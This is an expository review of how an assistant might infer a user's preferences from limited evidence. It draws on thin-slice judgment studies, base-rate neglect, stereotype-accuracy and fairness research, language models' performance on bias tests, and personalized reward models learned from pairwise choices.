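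Seeing a person in varied situations may improve judgments more than watching them for longer. Carney and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy increased as judges saw the same person in a larger and more varied set of situations, such as telling a joke and solving a logic problem. This fits the earlier calculation, in which messages from separate sittings provided more evidence than the same number from one sitting.

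### Whether a slice represents the rest of the conversation

A slice of a conversation is little use for predicting someone's later behaviour if it doesn't even resemble the rest of that conversation. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*, tested this resemblance in four sets of recordings, including job interviews and medical consultations. They took slices of 30 seconds or one minute and measured six behaviours, though only one set of recordings covered all six.

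People who looked at their partner a lot in one slice usually did so in the others, with a typical correlation between slices of about .6. The correlation was about .4 for nodding and about .25 for speaking time. A researcher would need three slices to measure a person's usual level of gaze with a reliability of .80, six for nodding and 12 for speaking time.

Speaking time was the least consistent of the six behaviours, and it is the one most like the length of a user's messages. How long people speak presumably depends a great deal on what their partner has just asked, and message length probably depends on the task in the same way. The traveller's three short questions are therefore weak evidence of how long the fourth will be. They are weaker evidence of how long a reply the traveller wants, because that requires a further inference.

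Murphy and colleagues also found that the first one and a half to two minutes predicted the measured total well for every behaviour except speaking time. But in three of the sets that total covered only five or six minutes of each conversation, and in the fourth only three separate minutes. The total also included the opening minutes used to predict it. The result applies within a single conversation and doesn't show that the person would behave the same way next week.

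### The realistic accuracy model

The psychologist David Funder's *realistic accuracy model* helps to explain why some traits are easier to judge than others. It breaks an accurate judgment into four steps, which can be applied to a user who prefers short answers:

- *Relevance*: the preference must affect something the user does. If people who like short answers type just like everyone else, their typing is no help.
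- *Availability*: the behaviour must occur where the assistant can observe it. A user who silently skims a long answer leaves no trace in the chat.
- *Detection*: the assistant must notice the cue, for example that the user has just asked something that the fourth paragraph of its last answer already covered.
- *Utilization*: the assistant must interpret the cue correctly. The repeated question might mean that the answer was too long, but it might also mean that the explanation was unclear.

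A judgment fails if any of the four steps fails. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed 41% of the time.

The quantity and quality of information are also separate in the model. Extra messages mainly help with availability, because they give a relevant cue more chances to appear. They can't make an irrelevant cue relevant or correct a mistaken belief about what a cue means.

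Extraversion fits this account well. According to research that Carney and colleagues cite, it has more visible cues than any of the other four personality traits, and a conversation with a stranger gives people plenty of opportunity to show it. Openness and neuroticism have few cues, or conflicting ones. The model explains the results for intelligence less easily. Judges were somewhat accurate after five seconds, but another five minutes of conversation didn't improve their accuracy, perhaps because they didn't know which of the new cues to use.

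Preferences may be among the harder things to judge. Ambady and Rosenthal describe a 1938 experiment in which people who watched short films of strangers judged impulsiveness and intensity more accurately than an interest in ideas or a liking for quiet observation. Interests and likings are closer to what an assistant needs to infer, and people don't necessarily display them while doing something else.

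Unlike someone watching a video, an assistant can make cues available, for instance by offering both a short answer and a long one.

### How far the results apply to assistants

The main correlations come from averaging the judgments of groups, which cancels out many individual errors. The median study in the 1992 meta-analysis had 37 judges. An assistant is more like a single judge, and single judges in the experiment by Carney and colleagues had an average accuracy of .25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. A developer could run the same model many times and average its guesses, but this would remove only random errors, because every run would repeat the model's systematic errors in interpreting cues.

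Most of the judges could also see or hear the person. In the meta-analysis, judgments from the face and body together had an average correlation of .54, compared with .29 for judgments from written transcripts. The difference was not statistically significant, and only six results came from transcripts, so it is uncertain how much accuracy judges lose when they have only text. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that judges who see a face may also be relying partly on stereotypes that have some truth in them. A name or a dialect could prompt similar guesses from text.

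Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that had varied the length of written material. Its researchers divided college students' two-page personal narratives into fifths and asked readers to judge the writers' personalities. Reading more of the narrative improved judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness. For neuroticism, readers who saw the whole narrative did worse than those who saw only part of it, because the last fifth gave them no accurate information, so extra text can make judgments less accurate. Two pages about someone's own life probably reveal far more about the writer than three questions about a trip to Peru.

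Another difficulty is that a correlation measures how well a judge ranks people. A judge could correctly rank ten users by how much they want short answers and still believe that all ten want them when only two do. The correlation would be perfect, but an assistant that acted on the judge's beliefs would shorten its answers for eight people who didn't want that. An assistant has to decide whether a particular user's preference is strong enough to make a different response better, and ranking users accurately isn't enough to determine that.

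Even an accurate judgment of personality may be of little use for predicting a specific preference. Suppose an assistant's estimate of extraversion correlates .42 with the truth, the average for single judges in the experiment by Carney and colleagues, and extraversion correlates .3 with liking chatty replies. If extraversion is the only link between the estimate and the preference, the two will correlate at about .13, and the estimate will account for less than 2% of the variation in the preference. An assistant would usually do better to look for direct evidence of what kind of replies the user likes.

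Users often tell an assistant what they want or correct its mistaken impressions, but the people in the thin-slice videos never did this for the judges. These experiments are therefore a better guide to what an assistant can infer from a user's manner than to what it can learn from a remark like "too long, just the answer".

These experiments are also little help in deciding how confident an assistant should be. The judges in the experiment by Carney and colleagues made 39 ratings of each student, none of them about how sure the judge was. Their confidence can't be inferred from the accuracy score either, because a judge who felt certain of every rating would get the same score as one who gave identical ratings with serious doubts. Researchers would have to measure calibration separately.

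People act on early impressions. In one study that Murphy and Hall cite, almost a third of hiring managers said they had decided within the first five minutes of the interview whether an applicant was suitable. In the experiment by Carney and colleagues, judges' accuracy after five minutes was .55 for extraversion and .21 for intelligence. A manager who felt equally sure of both judgments would be overconfident about the applicant's intelligence, underconfident about their extraversion, or both.

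## Experiments on weighing group information against individual evidence

The judges in the thin-slice experiments had a little evidence about one person. An assistant often has group information as well, because the user has mentioned their age, job or country. Under Bayes' rule, the group information sets the starting odds and the individual evidence multiplies them. Psychologists have tested whether people combine the two this way and whether their beliefs about groups are accurate.

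### Base-rate neglect

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a panel had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Participants could earn a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel. One description was of Jack, who was careful and conservative and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

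Both groups had the same evidence about Jack, so only the base rates should have made their estimates differ. The odds of picking an engineer were 30:70 in one group and 70:30 in the other. The second group's estimated odds should therefore have been 5.44 times as high, whatever the description's likelihood ratio. A description that the first group put at 50% should have been at 84% in the second. The averages across the five descriptions were 50% and 55%, which makes the second group's odds only about 1.2 times as high.

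The participants knew how to use a base rate. When asked about a man picked at random, with no description, they correctly answered 30% or 70%.

Another of the five descriptions was of Dick, who was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. It had a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so the right answers were again 30% and 70%. The median answer was 50% in both groups, which was less accurate than the answers people gave with no description.

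Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how closely someone resembles a typical engineer and treat the resemblance as a probability. They tested this with a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was orderly, unsociable and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two rankings correlated at .97. More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

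The graduate students did not trust the sketch, because it came from a type of personality test that, by their median estimate, would identify the right field only 23% of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that people who read such sketches predict the right field about 55% of the time, and told others that the figure was 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 56% instead of 70%, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. When evidence is weak, the guess itself should move closer to what is common, and confidence in it should fall. An assistant would make the same mistake if it admitted it was unsure whether the traveller liked short answers but shortened every answer anyway.

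### How general the neglect is

Readers of this research often concluded that people ignore base rates altogether. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 summary in *Science*, described the two groups' estimates as "essentially the same", but the five-point difference between them was statistically significant.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. According to his review, people almost always give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task. They rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as counts of people, or when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual. Counts alone are evidently not enough to make people rely on base rates, since Kahneman and Tversky's participants knew there were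 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

Koehler also disputed the standard researchers use to call a judgment an error. Real base rates are often ambiguous or out of date, and people may have goals besides accuracy. In some situations, ignoring the base rate does not reduce accuracy because other evidence provides the same information. If a user in Brazil writes in Portuguese, the fact that most people in Brazil want answers in Portuguese gives an assistant little extra information.

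*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a published reply, found much of this persuasive but suggested that Koehler had overstated the case, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. In *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997), Koehler accepted that the literature reads differently depending on which hypothesis a researcher sets out to reject. The engineer and lawyer results, for example, refute both the claim that people ignore base rates, because the averages differed, and the claim that people use base rates as Bayes' rule requires, because the averages should have differed much more. For someone designing an assistant, how far people underuse base rates matters more than whether to call it neglect.

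People can also neglect how common the cue is. Suppose that 18 of the 24 users who type tersely want short answers, and so do 6 of the 8 users who complain about length. Each cue is right 75% of the time, but an observer will see terse typists who want short answers three times as often as complainers who do. Experiments since about 1980 have found that people tend to judge the more common of two equally accurate cues to be stronger. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, proposes treating this as a second form of base-rate neglect, which a person could show without showing the first. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate the two. Either way, a developer should divide the number of times a cue and a preference occur together by the number of times the cue occurs before deciding how much the cue reveals.

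### The dilution effect

The *dilution effect* is the tendency for irrelevant details to weaken a sound judgment. Suppose the evidence suggests an 80% chance that a user wants short answers, and the assistant then learns that the user owns a bicycle. Owning a bicycle has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance should stay at 80%. Someone who averages the evidence instead of multiplying the odds might treat the bicycle as a 50% cue and end up at 65%.

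Dilution usually means that useful evidence about an individual loses force when mixed with useless evidence. Dick's description displaced a base rate instead, so it supports the effect only indirectly, but the error is similar. It also shows that dilution need not make people more cautious. Among participants who knew that 30% of the men were engineers, the empty description raised the estimated chance that Dick was an engineer to 50%. If 5% of users hold a preference, an error in the same direction would make it look far more common than it is.

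Assistants with long memories have many chances to make this mistake, because many of the facts they store are irrelevant to the question. A clear remark such as "too long, just the answer" should carry as much weight among 150 irrelevant facts as it would alone.

### How accurate beliefs about groups are

In this research, a *stereotype* is any belief about what a group is like, true or false. Researchers measure a stereotype's accuracy by asking people for estimates, such as the percentage of each of five ethnic groups that graduates from college, and comparing the answers with census data or another outside standard.

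They can compare people's estimates with the true figures in two ways. A *correlation* shows whether people rank the groups correctly and get the relative sizes of the gaps right. A *discrepancy score* is the distance between an estimate and the true figure. Estimates can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Like the judge who ranks ten users correctly but thinks they all want short answers, people can achieve a perfect correlation with estimates that are far too high. If 48%, 50% and 52% of three age groups wanted short answers and someone reversed the figures, the correlation would be −1, but no estimate would be more than four points out. An assistant needs the discrepancy to be small because it has to work from an actual probability.

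Researchers also distinguish *consensual* accuracy, calculated from the average of many people's estimates, from *personal* accuracy, calculated for each person separately.

Social psychologist Lee Jussim argues for stereotype accuracy in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He counts more than 50 studies in which nearly all the correlations for consensual stereotypes, and about half of those for personal stereotypes, exceeded .50. Fewer than 5% of all effects in social psychology are that large.

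That comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of stereotypes, because averaging many people's estimates cancels their individual errors, as averaging the judges did in the thin-slice studies. Some of the correlations may also cover only a few groups. With five groups, estimates unrelated to the truth would produce a correlation above .50 about one time in five. But chance can't explain why the result recurs across dozens of studies, so the claim that most people know nothing about group differences is hard to defend.

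Jussim names two exceptions. Beliefs about national character often don't match the results of personality questionnaires, and beliefs about political opponents generally exaggerate real differences.

Psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall reviewed 57 studies of gender stereotypes published between 1975 and 2021 (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*). In 673 comparisons, people correctly identified whether men or women scored higher 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The average correlation was .77 for consensus estimates and .54 for individual estimates.

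People were worse at judging the size of the differences. They underestimated gender differences in occupations, cognitive abilities and academic performance, and overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Preferences about how an assistant should answer are probably closer to the traits people overestimated. If so, an assistant that relied on common beliefs about men and women would tend to personalize too strongly, even when it was right about the direction of a difference.

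### Objections to the accuracy findings

Jussim acknowledges that beliefs about national character look inaccurate when compared with personality questionnaires, but often look more accurate when compared with other measures. A known weakness of questionnaires is that people may rate themselves against their neighbours, so someone who is punctual by world standards could score as average in a punctual country.

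The beliefs tested in these studies are also not a random sample of what people believe about groups, because researchers can test only beliefs for which someone has collected good data, such as graduation rates. Censuses don't record how long pensioners want answers to be, and the accuracy of beliefs about education is little reason to trust a guess about this preference. Raj's study of chatbot ratings found that most demographic facts had no detectable effect on people's scoring habits.

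Another objection, which Jussim attributes to the psychologists Bian and Cimpian, is that most stereotypes are *generic* beliefs, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept although few mosquitoes carry it. In the SPSP essay, Jussim replies that they offer no data on how many stereotypes take this form, and that people with no statistical understanding could not produce such high correlations. This counts against the idea that people are statistically clueless, but someone could still give sensible percentages in a survey and rely on the generic belief when judging an individual. A memory entry such as "older users prefer detailed answers" is also generic, and an assistant can't use it properly without knowing how many older users it is true of.

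An accurate belief about a group may also reflect its members' circumstances more than their nature. Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men Into Social Roles*, proposed that people think of women as more caring and men as more assertive because they more often see women at home and men in high-status jobs. If they are right, the belief may be wrong about a woman in a role that more men than women hold, and an assistant that knew her job would learn little more from her gender.

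Acting on a belief about a group can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If an assistant infers that older users like simple explanations and gives them only those, it will record many cases of older users accepting simple explanations. Those acceptances are weak evidence of a preference because the users were offered no alternative.

### Why a true belief about a group can predict its members badly

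Suppose that users under 40 want answers of 200 words on average and users over 40 want 250. Within each group, preferred lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words, and the groups are equally large. An assistant given all this information has a perfectly accurate stereotype.

Age is a weak predictor of how long an answer any one user wants, accounting for about 6% of the variation in preferred length. In a randomly chosen pair of one older and one younger user, the older one will want the longer answer only 64% of the time. About 31% of the older users want answers shorter than the younger group's average.

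The table shows how far off the assistant's estimate of a user's preferred length would typically be. It assumes that the assistant may also have seen the user choose a length once, and that a single choice typically differs from the user's usual preference by 100 words.

| What the assistant knows | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 103 words |
| The user's age group | 100 words |
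| One choice the user has made | 72 words |
| Both | 71 words |

Knowing the age group reduces the error by three words, while one noisy choice reduces it by 31. Once the assistant has seen that choice, knowing the age group reduces the error by about one more word. Age would be more useful if the groups differed more or their members were more alike.

Groups can differ much more at the extremes. In this example, 6.7% of older users want answers of over 400 words, compared with 2.3% of younger ones. Older users are almost three times as likely to want very long answers, but an assistant that gave one to every older user would be wrong 93% of the time.

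### When facts about the individual displace the stereotype

People usually give individual facts more weight than group labels if the facts are relevant enough. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) cites a large meta-analysis of experiments in which participants judged a person from a group label, individual facts or both. Highly relevant individual facts had an average effect of .71 on the correlation scale, compared with .25 for the label, even when participants had no other information.

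Kahneman and Tversky also found that facts about the individual outweighed the group, and they called this an error. Whether it is one depends on the likelihood ratio. If a description is 50 times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the probability that the person is an engineer is 96% when engineers make up 30% of the group and 99% when they make up 70%, so ignoring the base rate hardly matters. Dick's description has a ratio of 1, so the right answers are 30% and 70%, and ignoring the base rate is a serious mistake. The meta-analytic figure of .71 comes from information that researchers had chosen to be highly relevant, so it doesn't show that people would be right to give three short questions about Peru the same priority.

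There is less evidence on whether using a stereotype makes judgments of individuals more accurate. The handful of studies Jussim knows of typically found that it did, but he considers them too few for a general conclusion.

Rubinstein and Jussim mainly discuss judgments that people don't make deliberately. Most of the experiments they review use the *Implicit Association Test*, in which people sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "Jonathan" shares a key with "doctor" than when "Elizabeth" does, researchers infer that the person associates Jonathan more strongly with being a doctor. A score of zero means no difference in speed.

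Facts about individuals reliably shift these associations, but by varying amounts. In some experiments, facts that contradicted a stereotype reversed the association. Participants who at first linked a White person with intelligence and a Black person with athletic ability did the opposite after reading descriptions of two people who didn't fit the stereotypes. In other experiments, the association weakened but kept its direction. Rubinstein and Jussim can't yet explain the difference, though the amount and quality of the information may matter.

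Liking is harder to shift than belief. In 21 of 23 studies of attitudes to celebrities, participants said they preferred the member of a stigmatized group, and in the other two they said they liked both people equally. In 13 of the 23, participants nevertheless favoured the other celebrity on the implicit test.

Individual evidence affects deliberate judgments more than implicit ones. In an experiment that Rubinstein and Jussim reanalysed, participants compared a strong and a weak college applicant of the same race. The applicants' records had an effect of 1.0 standard deviations on the implicit test and between 2.3 and 3.7 on direct ratings of intelligence, expected grades and competence. Part of that gap may come from the measures, since reaction times are noisy and participants can easily see which direct answer the experimenter expects. The experiments on stereotypes tested people right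 after they had read the facts, so it is unclear how long the effects last.

Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, tested the effect of conclusive facts about individuals. They told 574 people that one of Jonathan and Elizabeth was a doctor and the other a nurse. They measured what participants believed, then told some of them that Elizabeth was the doctor. On a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth), these participants' average answer moved from −0.32 to 2.64. On an implicit test, they still associated Jonathan with being the doctor. Their average score was −0.20, compared with −0.30 for people who had learned only where the two had gone on holiday.

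The pattern recurred with a scientist and an artist, and with the invented names Lapper and Affina, which participants could not have associated with anyone they knew. It disappeared when both people were men, and implicit associations followed the facts, so gender stereotypes probably caused the pattern.

These participants did not believe that Jonathan was the doctor, and their association scores are not probabilities. The experiment shows that a person can know a fact and still respond faster to the stereotype. Similarly, a language model might correctly repeat that a user is a surgeon but word its explanations for a nurse, the role it would otherwise have inferred. Developers would need to compare the explanations to detect this, because asking the model about the user would not reveal it.

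### Whether to use a true base rate at all

Before Cao and Banaji's participants learned whether Jonathan or Elizabeth was the doctor, most said the two were equally likely. This is statistically wrong, because doctors are more often men and nurses more often women. Cao and Banaji describe a conflict between a base rate principle, which favours the likelier answer, and a fairness principle, which gives both people an equal chance.

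Their other example has higher stakes. An employer is choosing between Colin and Jamaal and knows that one of them has a violent felony conviction. In the United States, people with such convictions are more likely to be Black than White, so going by the base rate, Jamaal is more likely to be the one convicted. If the employer rejects Jamaal for that reason and the conviction is Colin's, Jamaal has lost a job because of what other people did. He has grounds for complaint even if the employer's probability was perfectly calibrated.

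The law sometimes forbids judging individuals by group statistics, even when the statistics are accurate. Cao and Banaji note that American courts have rejected the use of base rates to establish guilt, and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on gender.

The argument for using base rates is that ignoring true information causes more mistakes overall, and those mistakes also harm people. But a policy that lowers the average error can still do a lot of harm. In the example of answer lengths, an assistant could give everyone 225 words, or it could give younger users 200 and older users 250. The second policy reduces the typical error from 103 words to 100, but it gives 45% of users an answer further from the length they want.

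Relying on group information harms people who don't resemble their group, and every other assistant that uses the same base rate will harm them again. These errors don't even out over a person's life, as random errors tend to. Being misjudged can also be insulting. An older programmer who receives a beginner's explanation may mind the assumption more than the extra reading.

If an assistant ignores group information, its default responses can also serve people with unusual needs badly. Many blind users listen to answers through a screen reader, but an assistant that assumed nothing about them might keep producing diagrams made of punctuation marks. Guessing that a blind user listens through a screen reader would probably help most blind users.

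Koehler's point about goals applies to this dispute. Someone who calls Jonathan and Elizabeth equally likely may know the base rate and decline to use it for moral reasons, not because of an arithmetic error. People can reasonably disagree about that choice when the group is the only evidence available. In Cao and Banaji's hiring example, however, the employer has no need to guess, because a background check that will settle the matter is about to arrive.

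Assistants are usually in a similar position. A user's next message may contain better evidence than their age or gender, and the assistant can also ask the user directly. In the table above, one choice by the user cut the benefit of knowing their age group from about three words to about one. The statistical case for group-based guesses is therefore strongest at the start of a conversation and soon weakens, but the fairness objection does not.

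### Language models on the same tests

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models 16 questions from research on human biases, 100 times each. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Older and smaller models did worse. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, gave mostly rational answers to only two.

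These models are several generations old, and the trend suggests that current ones would do better on the same questions. A good score may still overstate what a model can do for a user, because the classic problems appear in many textbooks and usually give the base rate. An assistant has to notice that it needs a base rate, find it, and apply it to a conversation that doesn't look like a probability problem. In the flight-booking experiments by Qiu and colleagues, most models barely improved after the user's first choice, although the task required the same kind of updating.

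Telling a model to be careful does not reliably reduce bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a set of judgment problems that covered base rates along with other biases, such as sticking with the status quo. Prompts intended to counter the biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Because the set mixes several errors, this result is weak evidence about base rates specifically. Bini and colleagues got a modest improvement by instructing models to think like a rational investor.

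On the fairness dispute, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found in 2019 that people use base rates themselves but condemn others for doing so. When participants estimated the chance that a man or a woman who had performed surgery was the doctor rather than the nurse, their answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule. Other participants read about "Person X", who learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Of these participants, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated Person X's statement as unfair and unintelligent. The inconsistency also appeared when the same people did both tasks.

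*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated these studies with GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). When gender was the only evidence, Claude typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 67%, and GPT-4o at about 73%. After learning who had performed surgery, both models shifted their estimates strongly towards that person.

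The models then judged Person X more harshly than people had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median human ratings for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. In a game where they divided 30 cents, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who used the base rate and 15 cents to one who called the man and woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount to both.

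Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the surgery example is weaker evidence for that in models than in people. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, any doctor or nurse who has performed surgery must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. Human participants thought some nurses do perform surgery, in which case the base rate can matter. The models' estimates could justify a low rating for accuracy, though not necessarily the lowest possible rating for fairness.

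The models' responses about other occupations are harder to justify. Both models also condemned Person X for thinking that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same. Many people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate is relevant. People's disapproval varied with the occupation and was not significant for construction workers, whereas the models strongly condemned all the judgments. Vitali and Banaji did not ask the models for their own percentages in these cases. Asking for them would better test whether a model uses gender in its own guesses while condemning others for it.

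## How accuracy grows with each added choice, rating or Like

Online services record people's choices one at a time, so researchers can measure how much more accurate guesses about a person become as the record grows. The best-known measurements use Facebook Likes, which users give to pages about bands, films, brands and causes.

### Facebook Likes

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Their model's predictions from the volunteers' Likes correlated with the questionnaire scores at .56, and ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at .49. If the scores, predictions and ratings all follow a bell curve, the model would place about 69% of people on the correct side of the average for a trait, and a friend would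 place about 66%.

According to Stanford News (2015), the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough to beat a family member but not a spouse.

Ten Likes were enough only because the model had learned from tens of thousands of other people what each Like tends to indicate about a person. The colleague had no such data. A company launching an assistant with no past users would also lack that data and could infer much less from ten clicks.

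The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human judges. They answered only ten questions about each person, or about two per trait, and such short questionnaires are noisy. Accuracy meant agreement with the volunteers' view of themselves, which the model had been built to predict. But the model's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the friends' did, so its advantage didn't come only from imitating questionnaire answers.

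An earlier study of over 58,000 Facebook users had found correlations of only .29 to .43 for the same five traits, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computer methods in psychology. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (2020) reused the 2015 predictions for 9,327 people and compared them with those people's self-ratings to see how authentically they presented themselves online. It treated a gap between the two as information about the person, whereas the 2015 study had treated it as the model's error. Nobody appears to have retested the thresholds of 10, 70, 150 and 300 Likes on new data, and they concern personality, which is at best an indirect guide to what someone wants from an assistant.

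### When a new user's record beats the popularity list

Recommender systems have to suggest films or songs to new users who haven't rated anything, which researchers call the *new-user problem* or *cold start*. They usually fall back on a list of popular items, the equivalent of an assistant's default response. This list is hard to improve on because most new users like popular things.

The formulas for repeated choices show when a user's own record becomes as accurate as the population average. Relying on the record alone gives an average squared error equal to the variance within one user's choices divided by the number of choices. Using the population average for everyone gives an error equal to the variance between users. The two errors are equal when the number of choices reaches the ratio of within-user to between-user variance, which is the sum a + b from the beta distribution. That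 takes one choice under Beta(0.5,0.5), four under Beta(2,2), and about 180 attempts for the baseball players of 1970.

Personalized recommendations might therefore beat a popularity list after a single rating on one service but need hundreds on another. Combining the user's record with the average helps sooner than using the record alone, as Raj found with chatbot ratings.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* points out that a long-standing user can become a new user again whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations did not cover. For example, someone who has discussed code with an assistant for a year may have revealed nothing about how they want medical advice explained.

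The same paper measured how much an assistant gains by asking questions instead of writing for the average user. Language models played users who each cared about two to four qualities of an answer, such as humour or formal definitions. A score of 0% meant the answer suited the user no better than one written with no information about preferences, and 100% meant it suited them as well as one written from their complete profile. Answers written for the average user scored 72% to 82% across four subjects. Asking five questions first raised the range to 77% to 87%, a gain of four to six points.

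The paper also reports that its method needed between 2.5 and over 15 times fewer questions than a language model trained by trial and error to question users. In three of the four subjects, however, that model did worse than an assistant that asked nothing and wrote for the average user. A developer who already has a good default should expect a gain closer to the four to six points.

### How a model learns one person's taste from choices

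Developers of language models often collect *pairwise choices*, in which a user sees two answers to the same request and picks one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers, including ones nobody has judged. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone, while a personalized one gives it a different score for each user.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) build a personalized reward model in two stages. They first use many users' choices to fit a small set of base functions, each of which scores answers on a quality that users disagree about. They don't specify these qualities in advance. When they asked GPT-4 to label the resulting qualities, its labels included "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

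The second stage is for the new user. The base functions stay fixed, and the system estimates only a short list of weights for how much this user cares about each quality:

*score of an answer = (weight 1 × quality 1) + (weight 2 × quality 2) + …*

*chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Suppose there are only two qualities, brevity and formality. Answer A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and answer B scores the reverse. A user with weights of 2 for brevity and 0.5 for formality gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 0.5, and will choose A about 82% of the time. A user with weights of 0.5 and 1 will choose A about 38% of the time. The system uses a user's choices to estimate the weights that would best explain them.

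With six to eight base functions, the system needs to estimate only six to eight numbers for each new user. A reward model trained only on one person's choices needed over 500 of them to reach full accuracy. The shared approach matched such models with about 4% of the data.

The system also chooses which pairs of answers to show, looking for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the weights that still fit the user's earlier choices. Fifteen pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

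To learn the base functions, the system needs many people's judgments of the same pairs of answers. Few public datasets contain such judgments, because participants usually ask their own questions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate users in most of their experiments.

### What the first few choices add

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, measured how a user's first choices affect accuracy. Their reward model reads the user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, and scores new answers against that list. They tested it on data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The reward model had to identify which of two answers a user had preferred, so random guessing would be right half the time.

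| Past choices the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

A reward model that ignored who the user was scored 67.2% on the same data. It beat the personalized model when only one or two choices were available. With three choices, the personalized model had a lead of 5.5 points, about twice its standard error. When the researchers built both models on a larger language model, the lead shrank to 2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

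Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes at least three choices to tell whether a user is consistent. Their curve supports this only weakly, because each figure has a standard error of about two points and four choices are too few to show whether accuracy has levelled off for good. The model also hadn't used all the information in the three choices. When it assessed each answer 16 times and added eight assessments based on similar users, accuracy rose to 75.9% without new evidence from the user.

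The gains were smaller on PRISM, the dataset that Raj used, where the personalized model scored 65.3% and the model that ignored the user scored 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, on PRISM without special training. Demographic details about the user raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0%, while the user's past choices raised it to 56.2%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which one choice was worth far more than knowing someone's age group.

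Other studies measure a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the user prefers the tailored answer to an untailored one. A win rate of 50% means tailoring made no difference overall. With simulated users, the system built by Shenfeld and colleagues had a win rate of 77% after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. A competing method started at 78% and stopped improving at 80%, and another reached only 61% after 20 choices. Accuracy therefore depends on the method as well as the number of choices.

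Shenfeld and colleagues then tested their system on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and one revised to suit their tastes. Volunteers chose the revised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

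This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the system learned about each individual, because the volunteers never compared an answer revised for them with one revised for somebody else. If most scientists at these universities like concise, confident answers, a system could win many comparisons by making every answer more concise and confident.

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 predict which answers each of 50 famous people would choose. For some of those people, they then trained a separate model on the predicted choices. A model trained on one person also got better at predicting other people's choices on everyday questions, so part of the improvement was unrelated to individual taste. The improvement didn't carry over to other people on questions chosen to divide them, such as those about politics or diet.

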